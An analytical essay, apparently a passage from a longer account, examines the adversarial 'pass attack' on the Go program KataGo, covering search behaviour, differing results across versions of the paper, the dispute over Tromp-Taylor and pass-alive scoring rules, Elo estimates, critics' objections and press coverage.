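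Tony Wang, one of the researchers, wrote in an online comment that KataGo can recognise that passing gives the adversary a forced win, but with a small search budget it lacks the foresight to avoid it. In the example, this recognition comes entirely from scoring the finished board, while the network's own estimate stays at 0.99.

KataGo may not avoid the loss even if it finds it. The table continues the example with the search formula from the account of the adversary's training, but omits the small deduction for untried moves.

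| Visit | Line tried | Value for White | Pass: visits and average | Capture: visits and average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current position | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Pass | 0.99 | 1, at 0.99 | 0 |
| 3 | Pass, then Black passes | 0 | 2, at 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | Pass, then Black passes | 0 | 3, at 0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | Pass, then Black passes | 0 | 4, at 0.25 | 0 |
| 6 | Pass, then Black passes | 0 | 5, at 0.20 | 0 |
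| 7 | Capture | 0.99 | 5, at 0.20 | 1, at 0.99 |
| 8 | Capture | 0.99 | 5, at 0.20 | 2, at 0.99 |

The search returns to the pass on visits 4 to 6 because the formula adds a larger bonus to moves that the policy head rates highly. Before visit 4, the pass has a sum of 0.495 + 1.1 × 0.90 × √2 / 3, or about 0.96. The untried capture starts from the current position's running average, which is 0.66 by then, so its sum is 0.66 + 1.1 × 0.10 × √2, or about 0.82. Each return to the pass reaches the same finished game, which the search counts again. The capture's sum first exceeds the pass's on visit 7, by 0.58 to 0.57.

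After eight visits, the pass has five visits and the capture has two. KataGo picks its move at random, with probability proportional to the number of visits raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. It would pass 71% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 86% of the time at 0.5, even though its search gives the pass an average value of 0.20 and the capture 0.99. The capture overtakes the pass on visit 12, and after 32 visits it has 25 visits to the pass's 6.

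The number of visits KataGo needs depends on how much probability the policy head gives the pass. If it gave the pass 60% and the capture 40%, the search would try the capture on its third visit and find that passing loses on its fourth. After eight visits, the capture would have five visits and the pass two.

How soon the search tries Black's pass also matters. Suppose that, after White's pass, KataGo's policy head gives three other black moves 30% each and Black's pass only 10%. The network rates all four replies as hopeless for Black, so only these probabilities distinguish them. The search would give each of the other three moves at least two visits before trying Black's pass, which wins the game.

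These searches are tiny compared with the ones KataGo used in training. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that the crowdsourced stage of training, which produced Latest, used 1,500 visits on thoroughly searched turns and 250 on the others. Either number would have been more than enough to avoid the mistake in the example. The policy head therefore probably didn't learn its mistake by imitating searches of positions like this one, and more likely was trained on few such positions.

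### Two sets of results

The pass-adversary trained only against victims that didn't search, and the researchers tested separately how well its strategy worked against victims that did. The two versions of their paper report very different results. In the table, A-MCTS-S and A-MCTS-R are search methods used by the adversary. A-MCTS-S predicts KataGo's moves from the policy head alone, while A-MCTS-R runs KataGo's search for every simulated reply.

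| Version | KataGo's visits | Adversary's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (November 2022) | 32 | A-MCTS-S | 80% |
| First | 32 | A-MCTS-R | over 99% |
| First | 64 | Larger search | 54% |
| Final (July 2023) | 8 | A-MCTS-S | 15.3% |
| Final | 8 | A-MCTS-R | 87.8% |
| Final | 16 | A-MCTS-R | 8% |
| Final | 32 or more | Either | No successful attack |

In the tests for the final version, the adversary used 200 visits per move. With A-MCTS-S, it won all 160 games against Latest without search, but only 15.3% of games when Latest had 8 visits. Search makes KataGo pass less often and makes A-MCTS-S's predictions less accurate, both of which could hurt the adversary here.

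A-MCTS-R corrects the predictions, and the adversary's win rate at 8 visits rises to 87.8%. An eight-visit search must therefore still pass in many positions, and an adversary that can predict them reaches one in most games. At 16 visits, even accurate predictions seldom help. The positions where the search still passes are probably those where the policy head very strongly favours the pass or where the search is slow to try the adversary's pass.

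The researchers also gave the adversary more visits with A-MCTS-S to see whether a larger search could make up for the poor predictions. Its win rate against KataGo at 8 visits didn't improve. A larger search can refine a plan, but a plan that depends on KataGo passing still fails if KataGo captures a stone instead. The first version's 54% win rate at 64 visits, though, had come with a larger adversary search.

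FAR AI puts the limit of the attack at around eight visits. It reports that the adversary wins those games much as it does against KataGo without search, by claiming a corner, and loses when KataGo plays on to the end and the board becomes very full.

The simple scripted players failed at even lower visit counts. All four did poorly once Latest had 4 visits, and 4 visits also made checkpoint 127 much harder to exploit. The pass-adversary's success at 8 visits therefore requires more than a crude pattern of stones. Part of the difference must come from A-MCTS-R, since the scripts choose their moves without predicting KataGo's replies.

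The researchers changed the match settings between the two versions of the paper, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. They do not mention the old results or explain the drop when they describe the new matches. A fall from over 99% to no success at 32 visits is too large to be due to chance, but the cause is unclear.

### David Wu's attempt to reproduce the attack

In November 2022, soon after the paper appeared, a participant in an online discussion relayed test results from Wu that cast doubt on the first set of figures. Wu had confirmed that the policy head alone was vulnerable. But when he gave KataGo even a tiny amount of search, it did not pass in the positions where the published game records showed it passing.

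The participant listed three possible explanations. First, the researchers had not used the newest version of KataGo, so its behaviour might have changed. Second, they had modified the program for their experiments and might have broken something. Third, KataGo's own code for playing matches between two copies of the program might have had a bug that made the attack succeed when it should have failed. The participant had the impression that Wu considered such a bug quite plausible.

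Wang and colleagues used KataGo's match command for most of their games, so a fault in the match code could have affected many of the results. But a secondhand suspicion is weak evidence of a bug, and most matches in the final version also used that command.

The final version supports Wu's main point, since 32 visits are enough to stop the attack, but it doesn't support the stronger impression that any search is enough. The two findings could both be right about the positions they cover, because Wu tested positions from games already played, whereas an adversary with A-MCTS-R can look for new positions where an eight-visit search still passes.

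KataGo's developers later changed how its search handles passes. *Various bugfixes for search and training*, the release notes, describes a problem that arose when the search happened to try an unlikely pass. The opponent's pass in reply could then prevent or greatly delay a correct evaluation. The release also made the search distinguish more carefully between rules that require players to capture dead stones before the game ends and rules that do not. According to the notes, the developers had discovered the odd behaviour in recent versions only a week or two earlier, so it does not readily explain the results of November 2022. It does show that an exact score at the end of a line is useful only if the search weights that line correctly.

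### How strong the beaten KataGo is

The size of the search also determines how impressive a win over KataGo is. The researchers used KGS rankings to compare Latest without search to the European top 100. Three bots running a network about 10 Elo points weaker than Latest ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on KGS. The eight human players listed for comparison ranked between 22nd and 54th on KGS and between 6th and 78th in Europe.

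KGS rankings can be too high or too low. People may concentrate less there than in a tournament, and some may cheat by using a Go program, which would inflate the human ratings. Players can also face the same bot repeatedly and adapt to it, while the bot stays the same.

The researchers reached their other estimate, an Elo rating of 2,738, through a chain of ratings from professional players down to Latest:

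1. ELF OpenGo, a program from another research group, won all 20 games against four top-30 professionals with 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time. That player had a rating of 3,845, so ELF OpenGo would have at least 4,245.
2. A later ELF OpenGo network was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395.
3. The best network from Wu's original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than this one when both used 1,600 visits. The researchers assumed that it would also have a rating of 4,395 at 80,000 visits.
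4. With only 1,600 visits, the same KataGo network would be about 834 points weaker.
5. Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against that network with 1,600 visits, which puts Latest another 823 points lower, at 2,738.

The accuracy of this estimate depends on its first step. The researchers note that 20 wins in 20 games is statistically compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. If ELF OpenGo beat the best human player only that often, every rating in the chain would drop by about 120 points.

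To estimate the strength of Latest with search, the researchers added the gains they had measured in games between KataGo networks. With 8 visits, Latest is about 325 points stronger than without search, for a rating of 3,063, within the top 500 in the world. With 512 visits, its estimated rating is 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player. The researchers consider it superhuman beyond 128 visits.

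In games between programs, ratings rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of visits doubled. Interpolating between 8 and 512 visits on that basis gives about 3,300 at 16 visits, 3,540 at 32 and 3,780 at 64. These estimates are rougher than the chain itself, because the gains might be different against people.

The first version of the paper claimed that the attack won more than half its games against KataGo with enough search to be near-superhuman. KataGo with 64 visits fits that description, since its rating of about 3,780 is just below the best human player's 3,845. But in the final version's tests, the pass-adversary doesn't succeed at 64 visits, or even at 32. The strongest KataGo it usually beats in those tests has 8 visits and a rating of 3,063. On the Elo scale, a player with that rating would win about one game in 90 against the best human.

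That is still a strong opponent, so the lower figures undercut only the claim that the pass attack beats near-superhuman play. Whether a network without search is a fair target is a separate question.

The final version bases its claim to beat superhuman play on the cyclic attack instead, which captures a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games when Latest used 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when Latest used 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses the group. The pass attack is easier for search to detect because the game ends as soon as the adversary answers KataGo's pass with its own.

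## Whether KataGo was trained and tested under the same rules

Without search, KataGo passes in positions where passing loses the game under the scoring used. The network would not be at fault if KataGo had learned Go under rules that made the pass safe. Critics soon raised this possibility. On 2 November 2022, the day after the paper came out, Synced's *Befuddling AI Go Systems* (2022) reported that Reddit discussions involving the paper's authors and KataGo's developers had focused on the peculiarities of Tromp-Taylor scoring.

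### The case for a mismatch

The objection rests on one sentence in the original KataGo paper, where Wu wrote that self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules "modified to not require capturing stones within pass-alive-territory". During training, KataGo could therefore pass without capturing enemy stones in its pass-alive territory and still score that territory. The policy head would have learned to imitate searches that gained nothing by capturing such stones, and the value head would have learned from results that credited the territory to KataGo.

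Wu also added a small bias towards passing to self-play, for positions where passing and playing on would lead to the same score. A program trained this way should learn to pass as soon as playing on would not improve its score.

In the caption to the main example in the first version of the attack paper, Wang and colleagues called Tromp-Taylor the standard ruleset for computer Go and did not mention Wu's modification. Anyone who read the two papers together could conclude that KataGo had trained under a lenient rule and lost under a strict one. In that case, the adversary would have exploited the difference, and KataGo would have played correctly by the rules it had learned.

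Whether this is right depends on what counts as pass-alive territory. KataGo's definition covers far less than a Go player may expect, since the phrase can suggest any area where enemy stones are dead.

### Pass-alive groups and pass-alive territory

KataGo's rules page defines a string as a *pass-alive group* if no series of consecutive enemy moves could capture it.

Strings avoid capture by having two eyes, which are separate spaces that a group encloses. If a string has only one eye, the opponent can fill all its other liberties and then capture it by playing on the last empty point in the eye. If it has two, the opponent can't finish filling either eye, because the last stone would have no liberties and the string would still have a liberty in the other eye.

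The definition of *pass-alive territory* builds on this. To find White's, take a connected set of points that White does not occupy, and make it as large as possible. It may contain both empty points and black stones, and only white stones and the edge of the board enclose it. The set is pass-alive territory for White if it meets two conditions:

- Every white string that borders it is a pass-alive group.
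- Every point in it, with at most one exception, is next to a white pass-alive group.

The same definition applies to Black with the colours reversed.

Under the second condition, Black can never build a living group inside. Black would need two eyes, each including a point that touches none of White's uncapturable stones, and the condition allows only one such point. KataGo's modified rules therefore remove a black stone only from places where Black could not make two eyes even with unlimited free moves.

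### Benson's algorithm

KataGo finds pass-alive strings with a method that David Benson published in 1976. The method needs only the current position, so KataGo does not have to try every sequence of enemy moves, which no program could do.

To find White's pass-alive groups, the algorithm starts with all the white strings and all the regions between them, where a region is again a connected set of points without white stones. A region is *vital* to a string if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that string. The algorithm repeats two steps:

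1. Discard every white string that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Discard every region that borders a discarded string.

The second step may deprive another string of a vital region, so the first step may then discard that string too. When neither step removes anything more, the remaining strings are the pass-alive groups. (KataGo's rules page mentions that the algorithm needs a slight adjustment if the rules let players capture several of their own stones at once.)

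Suppose a black string encloses two spaces. One is a single empty point, and the other has two points, one empty and one with a white stone. Every empty point in both spaces is a liberty of the black string, so both regions are vital to it and the string is pass-alive. Both points of the larger space touch the string, which makes the space pass-alive territory. Under the modified rules, the program removes the white stone before scoring and Black gets two points for the space. Under plain Tromp-Taylor rules, White gets one point for the stone and nobody gets the empty point, so Black's margin is three points worse.

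In this position, Black could safely leave the stone alone in training but would lose points by doing so under the strict rules. The exemption does not cover even an ordinary walled-off corner, however. In a four-by-five corner containing one dead white stone, only the eight points along Black's wall touch black stones. The other twelve do not, and the definition allows only one such point. The corner isn't vital to the wall either, because most of its empty points are not liberties of the wall. Black has to capture the white stone under both sets of rules, or at least subdivide the corner with more stones until it meets the definition.

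### Why KataGo loses under both sets of rules

KataGo's area in the published attack games is much larger and more open than that corner. In the example with the adversary as Black, KataGo's white stones surround a wide, mostly empty region. Each white string touches only a few of the region's empty points, so the region is not vital to it. The strings also lack a pair of small eyes, so Benson's algorithm discards them. If White kept passing, Black could surround and capture them. The exemption therefore does not apply, the scattered black stones stay on the board, and KataGo loses.

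The invented position from the account of how KataGo loses shows roughly how far such an area is from qualifying. White has 44 stones outside Black's corner, and each touches at most four other points, so they touch at most 176 in total. Outside the corner there are 201 points that White does not occupy, so at least 25 of them touch no white stone. If the area forms a single region, as open areas do, that is at least 24 too many to qualify, even if all of White's stones were safe.

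The table compares the three positions.

| Position | Tromp-Taylor rules | Modified Tromp-Taylor rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two-point space of a pass-alive black string, with one white stone inside | Black 0, White 1 | Black 2, White 0 |
| Black corner of four by five points, with one white stone inside | Black 0, White 1 | Black 0, White 1 |
| Invented attack position | Black wins 136 to 50.5 | Black wins 136 to 50.5 |

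The adversary's corner is not pass-alive either, because White could capture its wall if Black always passed. It may seem unfair that Black still scores the whole corner while White scores nothing for an area that is no less secure.

Under both sets of rules, a player scores every empty point that reaches only that player's stones, even if the territory is not pass-alive. Pass-alive status matters only earlier, when the program decides whether to remove enemy stones. As FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* points out, Black's corner contains none of KataGo's stones, so there is nothing to remove. KataGo's area would also count if it contained none of the adversary's stones.

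### How the dispute developed

In an online discussion of the paper, one participant quoted Wu's sentence and wrote that the attack worked only because KataGo was playing under different rules from those it was trained on. After looking up the definition of pass-alive, the same person withdrew the claim and wrote that the researchers were right. This person's reason, that the scattered black stones were not pass-alive, was slightly wrong. Another participant pointed out that the status of the surrounding white stones is what matters, checked the first game on the researchers' website, and found that the white stones were not pass-alive either.

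A second critic argued that KataGo plays by human rules and that the attack exploits technicalities of computer Go. The critic then downloaded KataGo, read its description of the rules, and added a note that the situation was less clear-cut than it had seemed.

Wu's paper reports that KataGo's first main training run already used a version of Tromp-Taylor rules. This rules out another suggestion, that the developers had added Tromp-Taylor scoring as an afterthought and the researchers had therefore at best found a programming bug. Players who used the program also knew about the rules. In *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, a participant explained that KataGo basically uses Tromp-Taylor rules, like other programs that learn from self-play. The participant compared an early pass to leaving a hole in the border of one's territory, which can lose a game under human rules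 even if closing the hole would have won it.

Tony Wang answered the critics in the online discussion where the first two had posted. He wrote that the team had built the attack from KataGo's source code and trained the adversary under the rules used to train KataGo. He also said that the victim would not have won the paper's sample games under any area-scoring rules KataGo has ever supported.

Kellin Pelrine, who also raised the objection, later joined the research team. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper does not list him as an author, but FAR AI's page for the paper, dated 8 January 2023, does.

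### The settings in the attack games

In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues explain that they configured KataGo to play by the modified rules and scored the games under those rules rather than the strict ones. KataGo would have lost under either set, but they tested it with the same exemption it had in training, which removes the other half of the objection.

KataGo's network also receives information about the rules as input. In 2019, Wu listed the rule on repeated positions, the rule on self-capture and the komi among the inputs. Later versions of KataGo learned to play under several scoring systems, and Wang wrote that their network takes the current rules as an input. The input therefore indicates whether dead stones will count against KataGo.

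Two more of Wu's inputs are directly relevant to the pass. One marks each player's pass-alive area, and the other records which of the last five moves were passes. If Latest has equivalent inputs, they give its network enough information to determine that most of its large area is not exempt and, after the opponent passes, that a second pass would end the game. The policy head would still have to learn how to combine this information with the positions of the stones, and no input gives the score directly.

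Another possible explanation for the early pass is that KataGo's friendly passing feature was on. According to the release notes for version 1.8.1, this feature makes KataGo pass more often without clearing up many dead stones when the opponent has just passed and no gainful moves are left. The feature is on when the user selects a set of rules by name, such as Japanese, unless that name is Tromp-Taylor. When the user specifies the rules through individual options, a setting called friendlyPassOk controls the feature, and it is off by default.

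Wang and colleagues switched friendlyPassOk off in all their training and test games. The setting would not fit the attack well anyway, because KataGo passes first in the games they analysed. It may help explain why the novice on the team could beat a bot that had friendlyPassOk on, since a human who is ahead on the mechanical count can pass first and hope the bot passes in reply. Anyone who tried the attack positions after setting KataGo to Chinese rules by name would also have had friendly passing on, and so would not have been testing the same program.

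### How often KataGo trained under these rules

KataGo trained under many sets of rules, so its training could have included the modified Tromp-Taylor rules without using them often. Wang and colleagues write that these rules made up a plurality of the training data, meaning no other combination of rules was more common. In a footnote, they report that Wu gave them an estimate of a few percent, or about 10 to 20% with close variants included.

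The two statements are compatible because there are so many combinations of rules that even the most common one can easily account for just a few percent of the games. Three rules on repeated positions, two on self-capture and two scoring systems make 12 combinations. If all were equally likely, each would account for about 8% of the games, and KataGo's further options would make each share smaller.

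Latest trained on 2.90 billion rows of data, so even 3% would be 87 million rows, and 10 to 20% would be 290 to 580 million. The larger figures are more relevant to the pass attack, because a different rule on repeated positions or self-capture does not change what happens after two passes in a position like those in the attack. KataGo would therefore have learned the same thing about unfinished territory from games under the close variants.

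But these figures include every kind of position, and most come from the opening and the middle of the game, where passing is not a serious option. The network needed examples of positions with large, open territories containing dead stones, where the player to move could lose by passing. The figures don't show how many of those it had.

Training under the other sets of rules could even have taught KataGo that passing is safe in positions like these. Under its territory scoring, a player can pass while the opponent's dead stones are scattered over a wide area, then capture them in the clean-up phases. Such a position might look almost the same as one from the pass attack, and only the scoring input would show that passing is safe in the first but loses the game in the second. If the policy head gives that input too little weight, it will pass in both.

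This seems a more likely source of confusion than the exemption that started the dispute. Pass-alive territory consists mostly of small or narrow spaces, because nearly every point in it has to touch a pass-alive group, so it doesn't look much like the open areas in the attack games. One could test the idea by giving Latest a published losing position twice, once with the input set to area scoring and once with it set to territory scoring. If the policy head gave the pass nearly the same probability both times, it would not be applying the rules specified in its input.

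### What search can show about training

One participant in the online discussion argued that KataGo's loss without search must reflect more than a difference between the training and testing rules, because with enough visits KataGo finds that passing would lose and doesn't pass.

The argument is sound for the games themselves. The search scores a double pass under whatever rules the user has set, and KataGo avoids the pass because those rules make it a loss. If KataGo had been playing by a lenient rule while the researchers scored its games by a strict one, more search would not have helped, because the search would have scored the double pass as a win for KataGo.

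But the search would behave the same way whatever rules the network had trained under. The policy head of a network trained only on games with territory scoring and clean-up phases might favour the pass in every attack position. If the user set the program to modified Tromp-Taylor rules, a large enough search would still score the double pass as a loss and choose another move. The search's behaviour therefore shows only which rules the program applies during a game, so the rules of its training games have to be established from Wu's paper and his estimate.

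The participant who had checked the white stones drew a similar distinction, arguing that KataGo's developers had programmed it to be aware of the technicality, but that this did not mean the network had been trained to avoid it. Wang replied that the network learns to imitate its own search, so training pushes it to do without search whatever KataGo does with search.

Wang's reply holds only for positions that came up in training. Both sides in self-play normally try to win by playing well, so they would have little reason to scatter hopeless stones over an open area and wait for a pass. The other participant thought such positions might have been too rare for the network to learn from, but did not claim to know. Wang and colleagues themselves conjecture that the attack games look very different from self-play, which is consistent with this.

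Someone could measure how rare these positions were by searching the training games that the KataGo project publishes. A program would look through the games played under area scoring for positions in which a pass would have let the opponent end the game and win, although the player's search expected to win by playing on. If there were millions of these positions, the network failed to learn something that its training had covered well. If there were only a handful, the rules were the same in training and testing, but the training games almost never included positions where the rules mattered in this way.

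## Whether the loss is a real failure or a technicality

KataGo lost these games under rules it had trained on, so critics of the attack couldn't blame the losses on a change of rules. Many still thought the result meant little. Go players said KataGo had won under any scoring method people use. Others said the researchers had tested a part of the program that hardly anyone uses alone, or had rediscovered something well known.

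### The human-rules objection

In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the forum thread about the attack, one player wrote that the researchers had beaten the server or the ruleset rather than KataGo. Another noted that every ruleset on that server lets players remove dead stones before the count. In another online discussion, someone who had learned Go as a child compared the attack to announcing that five stones in a row now wins, then beating a program that never tries to prevent it.

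But KataGo had never trained on five in a row, while modified Tromp-Taylor was at least as common in its training as any other combination of rules. Another participant argued that the "real" rules of Go don't matter for research, as long as training exposed the program to the odd rule. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on and that they had configured it to use. They also explained on their website that they chose these rules partly because a program cannot automatically score a game under the rulesets that the Go server KGS supports.

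In a post to a mailing list about complex systems, Alex (2022) accepted that the scoring matched KataGo's training but still rejected the researchers' conclusion. Alex argued that they had found positions where the scoring departs from the game of Go, rather than ones KataGo plays badly. KataGo would then be more robust at Go than the scoring rule used to train it.

This explains why KataGo's assessment of the board looks right to a Go player, but it doesn't justify the pass. Capturing the dead stones was as good as passing under human area rules and far better under the Tromp-Taylor rules used in the game.

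The claim that KataGo wins under human rules also depends on what happens after the two passes. If the players agree on which stones are dead, KataGo wins easily. If the adversary disputes their status, KataGo has to capture them in further play, and if it passed again instead, it would lose under the KGS tournament procedure. The published games stop at the second pass, so they don't show what KataGo would do next.

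### Whether the early pass serves human players

One participant in the online discussion thought KataGo deserved praise. The participant argued that KataGo's developers built it for human players, who would find it annoying if it ignored the normal human rules. The participant therefore took the early pass as a sign that KataGo serves what people care about rather than a score that is easy to compute. Since the researchers' funder works on aligning AI with human values, the participant found it strange that nobody had congratulated KataGo. A player in the forum thread likewise thought KataGo would be no fun to play against if it captured every dead stone before passing.

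Neither KataGo's settings nor its training explains its passes as a convenience for users. The setting made for that purpose, friendlyPassOk, was off in all the games. Self-play did include a small bias towards passing, but only where passing and playing on lead to the same score. That bias doesn't cover the attack games, where KataGo lost by passing when it would have won by playing on.

The value head's output also counts against this reading. The value head learns to predict who won under the rules of each training game, not whom people would call the winner. If KataGo were giving up a formal win to follow human custom, the value head should have predicted a loss after the pass, but it gave KataGo a chance of winning above 99.5%.

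Varying the amount of search tests this more directly. With enough visits, the same program with the same settings stops passing early. If early passing reflected a preference for human custom, looking a few moves further ahead should not eliminate it.

After trying KataGo, the same participant proposed another explanation, that under area scoring KataGo captures only as many stones as it needs to win and ignores extra points. Someone else replied that KataGo does play for larger wins, since it maximises roughly the chance of winning plus a small bonus for the margin. It leaves dead stones on the board when capturing them would gain nothing under the rules it is using. In the attack games, capturing them decides who wins, so even a program built only to win should have captured them.

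The person who made this reply also saw something good in KataGo's behaviour. Training could in principle have taught the network to avoid these passes, but it ended up behaving in a way that suits people. This is fair for a friendly game, where an early pass saves both sides some tedious moves. But the behaviour is convenient by accident, and only as long as the opponent is honest about which stones are dead.

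### A gap that search covers

The same person gave a more careful defence of KataGo. They accepted that the network's output without search is wrong and that the adversary exploits it, but denied that this is a defect. They argued that the network's job is to suggest moves for the search to check, and that KataGo would not need to search if the network could solve every position by itself.

The person compared KataGo to a driver on a road strewn with lifelike models of children and, very rarely, a real child. A tired driver acting on instinct would eventually hit a real one, while an alert driver would notice something odd and start checking. Driving schools could prepare people for such roads, but the lessons would take time away from more common dangers or make everyone drive more slowly. Training KataGo to spot the attack would likewise use part of its network and weaken its ordinary play,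 or else make it reluctant to pass against people. The same person, relaying a chat among Go programmers, said David Wu was untroubled by the attack because it arises only in artificial positions and search almost completely fixes it.

We can only guess how much of its network's capacity KataGo would need to recognise the danger of passing. It may need little, since the adversary's much smaller network learned to predict the outcomes of these games accurately. But that network had to learn about only one opponent, while KataGo's has to play well against everyone.

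Another difference from driving is that a driver meets the strange road by chance, while an adversary can bring about a losing pass in more than 99% of its games against Latest without search. The rarity of such positions in ordinary play therefore doesn't help a program that faces hostile opponents. It does help people who use KataGo to review their own games, since neither player in those games was trying to make KataGo pass.

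A Reddit user called icosaplex suggested an experiment to Wang and colleagues that bears on this dispute. They would train KataGo's network further on positions like these, so that it learns not to pass and to expect a pass in reply, then freeze it and attack it again. If a slightly updated adversary still won, the network would have gained only narrow protection, and the weakness would resemble the errors of image classifiers, which are almost impossible to fix. If the attack failed, KataGo would simply have seen too few such positions before. Comparing the network's ordinary strength before and after the training would also show how much the protection weakened it.

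icosaplex may be Wu. The user said that KataGo's recorded self-play moves used 1,500 visits, the same number that Wu gave the researchers. But other people familiar with KataGo's training could have known that number too.

### The component-or-system objection

Other Reddit users objected to testing the network without search. One accused the researchers of breaking a component in isolation and drawing conclusions about "dramatically different systems". This critic thought it meant little that a system fails in unfamiliar positions after someone removes its failsafes. The objection has some force because, according to icosaplex, programs in serious matches typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move, and their networks are small partly so that the search can run them that often.

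The critic also blamed the losses with a few visits on how KataGo chooses its moves. As in the invented eight-visit search above, KataGo can find that a pass loses and still choose it because the pass has the most visits. The critic believed that a newer method, developed for DeepMind's MuZero, would avoid this mistake after examining the pass once. In the invented example, even a program that chose the move with the best average value would have captured. Some of the pass-adversary's wins at eight visits may therefore be due to how KataGo chooses a move from its search results. Gleave replied that the team would look into testing other ways of choosing moves.

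Gleave also accepted part of the main objection, calling it a fair criticism that the researchers had treated KataGo's network as if it were meant to play well by itself, when it is part of a larger program. The team wanted to extend the attack to KataGo with more search. But Gleave still thought the network deserved testing. Playing without search is unusual, but some KGS bots do it and regularly beat strong players. An adversary also does not have to stick to familiar positions. Gleave was more impressed by the complaint that the attack assumes a victim that never learns from its losses.

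Gleave's broader reason was that many AI systems have no search to rely on. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, chose their actions directly from their networks, and adding search to them would be a research problem in its own right. Gleave wrote that Wang and colleagues had partly wanted to refute the belief that a network automatically becomes robust once it is good enough on average. Replying to icosaplex, Gleave was sympathetic to relying on search but worried that developers were putting far more resources into scaling up networks such as GPT-3 than into search-like methods that might solve the problem.

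The pass attack is good evidence against that belief, because Latest without search beats nearly all human players and still loses this way. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, because they trained without search and had to handle their opponents' tricks unaided, whereas KataGo's network always had search to correct it during training.

Gleave thought this difference shouldn't matter much, and expected the network alone to play about as well as an earlier network did with search. Another user, ummicantthinkof1, disagreed. During self-play, the search may explore a line in which the opponent plays hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, find the refutation, and abandon the line. The game never reaches such a position, so the network never learns the refutation. A network that trained without search would have encountered the attack and learned to answer it.

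This account fits KataGo's training, which records only the positions that the games reach. Search may have prevented losing passes so reliably in training that the network never had to learn to avoid them. If so, the loss without search is a real failure, but it reflects the network's reliance on search more than a general flaw in self-play.

Gleave also argued that if the value head is badly wrong about some kind of position, searching more reduces the program's errors without eliminating them. A search can seldom reach the end of a game, so it has to rely on the value head to judge the positions where it stops. The pass attack is a poor example of this, because the search can use the exact score in that case. Gleave acknowledged that the attack's failure at 128 or more visits was a weakness.

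To ummicantthinkof1, the attack was a special case because the game ended quickly. KataGo sometimes plays carelessly when it is far ahead, but an opponent who is losing badly usually has to make the game close again before winning, which returns KataGo to familiar positions that it plays well. Mechanical scoring after two passes lets the opponent win without doing this, so a weakness there need not imply others. The later cyclic attack, which works even against deep search, counts against this view and fits Gleave's argument about the value head much better.

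### Whether the result was new

A critic on Twitter who knew multi-agent systems research, the study of programs that interact with one another, objected that the finding was old. Textbooks already explain that naive self-play can produce exploitable policies, and researchers have studied for decades how to make policies less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always learns to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back without ever learning to mix the three equally, which is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit.

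The researchers answered that they understood why a specialist would be unsurprised, but that most machine-learning experts they had consulted beforehand expected the attack to fail. They added that self-play is still widely used and has produced famous successes, so its limitations ought to be common knowledge.

Textbooks already established that self-play can fail, but not that it fails in a strong Go program or that twenty days on one processor are enough to show it. Some research even gave reason to expect otherwise. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that a player who beats a strong opponent should also beat weaker ones. The pass-adversary, which beats KataGo and loses to a beginner, is a clear counterexample. A participant in the online discussion agreed that the demonstration was new and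 interesting, but wanted the paper to give earlier work more credit. The participant also warned that people who study AI alignment partly apart from the rest of the field are especially likely to rediscover what others already know.

Earlier results in Go are a more serious challenge to the claim of novelty. In the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues reported beating a copy of AlphaZero in 90% of games when it did not search and in 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues compared the 800-visit copy with two older Go programs and estimated its Elo rating at between 3,174 and 3,813. They also compared it with Lee Sedol, using his match against AlphaGo, and estimated that it was slightly stronger than him. Even the lowest Elo estimate is above the 3,063 they gave KataGo with 8 visits, the strongest version that the pass-adversary usually beats in their final tests.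 By these estimates, Timbers and colleagues had beaten a stronger opponent than the pass-adversary did, so Wang and colleagues' claim to have gone further depends on the cyclic attack.

Passing played a part in the 2020 version of the work. Timbers and colleagues describe a game in which their program waits until the board is almost full before passing. Both players then pass, and their program wins the mechanical count, although AlphaZero's value head had predicted a certain win for AlphaZero. The policy head gave passing a very low probability, so the search did not consider a pass until the very end. In one case, a longer search lowered the estimated value of the pass to 0.23, but the pass had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues guess that AlphaZero had seen boards like this only at the very start of its self-play training and had since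 stopped evaluating them as losses.

This mistake differs slightly from KataGo's. KataGo's policy head gives passing too high a probability while the board is still mostly open, whereas AlphaZero's gave passing almost no probability until the board was nearly full. But in both cases the value head predicts a win, two passes end the game, and the score contradicts the result human players would give. The 2020 version had therefore already shown that a strong self-trained Go program could lose this way.

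The same may not be true of the 90% result, because the two versions used different copies of AlphaZero. The earlier copy was the team's own implementation. Timbers and colleagues told the KataGo researchers that the later one came from the original AlphaZero code and completed the full training run. The 2020 games therefore don't show how the later copy lost.

### How the press presented the result

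Press reports mostly left out what troubled Go players, which was that a person would have scored these games as wins for KataGo. Vice's *Scientists Found a Way to Defeat a 'Near-Superhuman' Go-Playing AI*, from November 2022, reported win rates between 50% and 99%, depending on how far KataGo looked ahead. It quoted Tony Wang's online comment about KataGo's lack of foresight but did not mention the dispute over scoring. It also described the adversary as forcing KataGo into a corner, but the adversary takes the corner and leaves KataGo the rest of the board.

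Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* compared the attack to stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. It said the adversary creates a pattern of stones that KataGo wrongly judges to be favourable, and that KataGo then capitulates. But KataGo passes rather than resigns, and most Go players would also judge its position favourable. The stop sign comparison is therefore imperfect, because people looking at the sign can see that the car is wrong.

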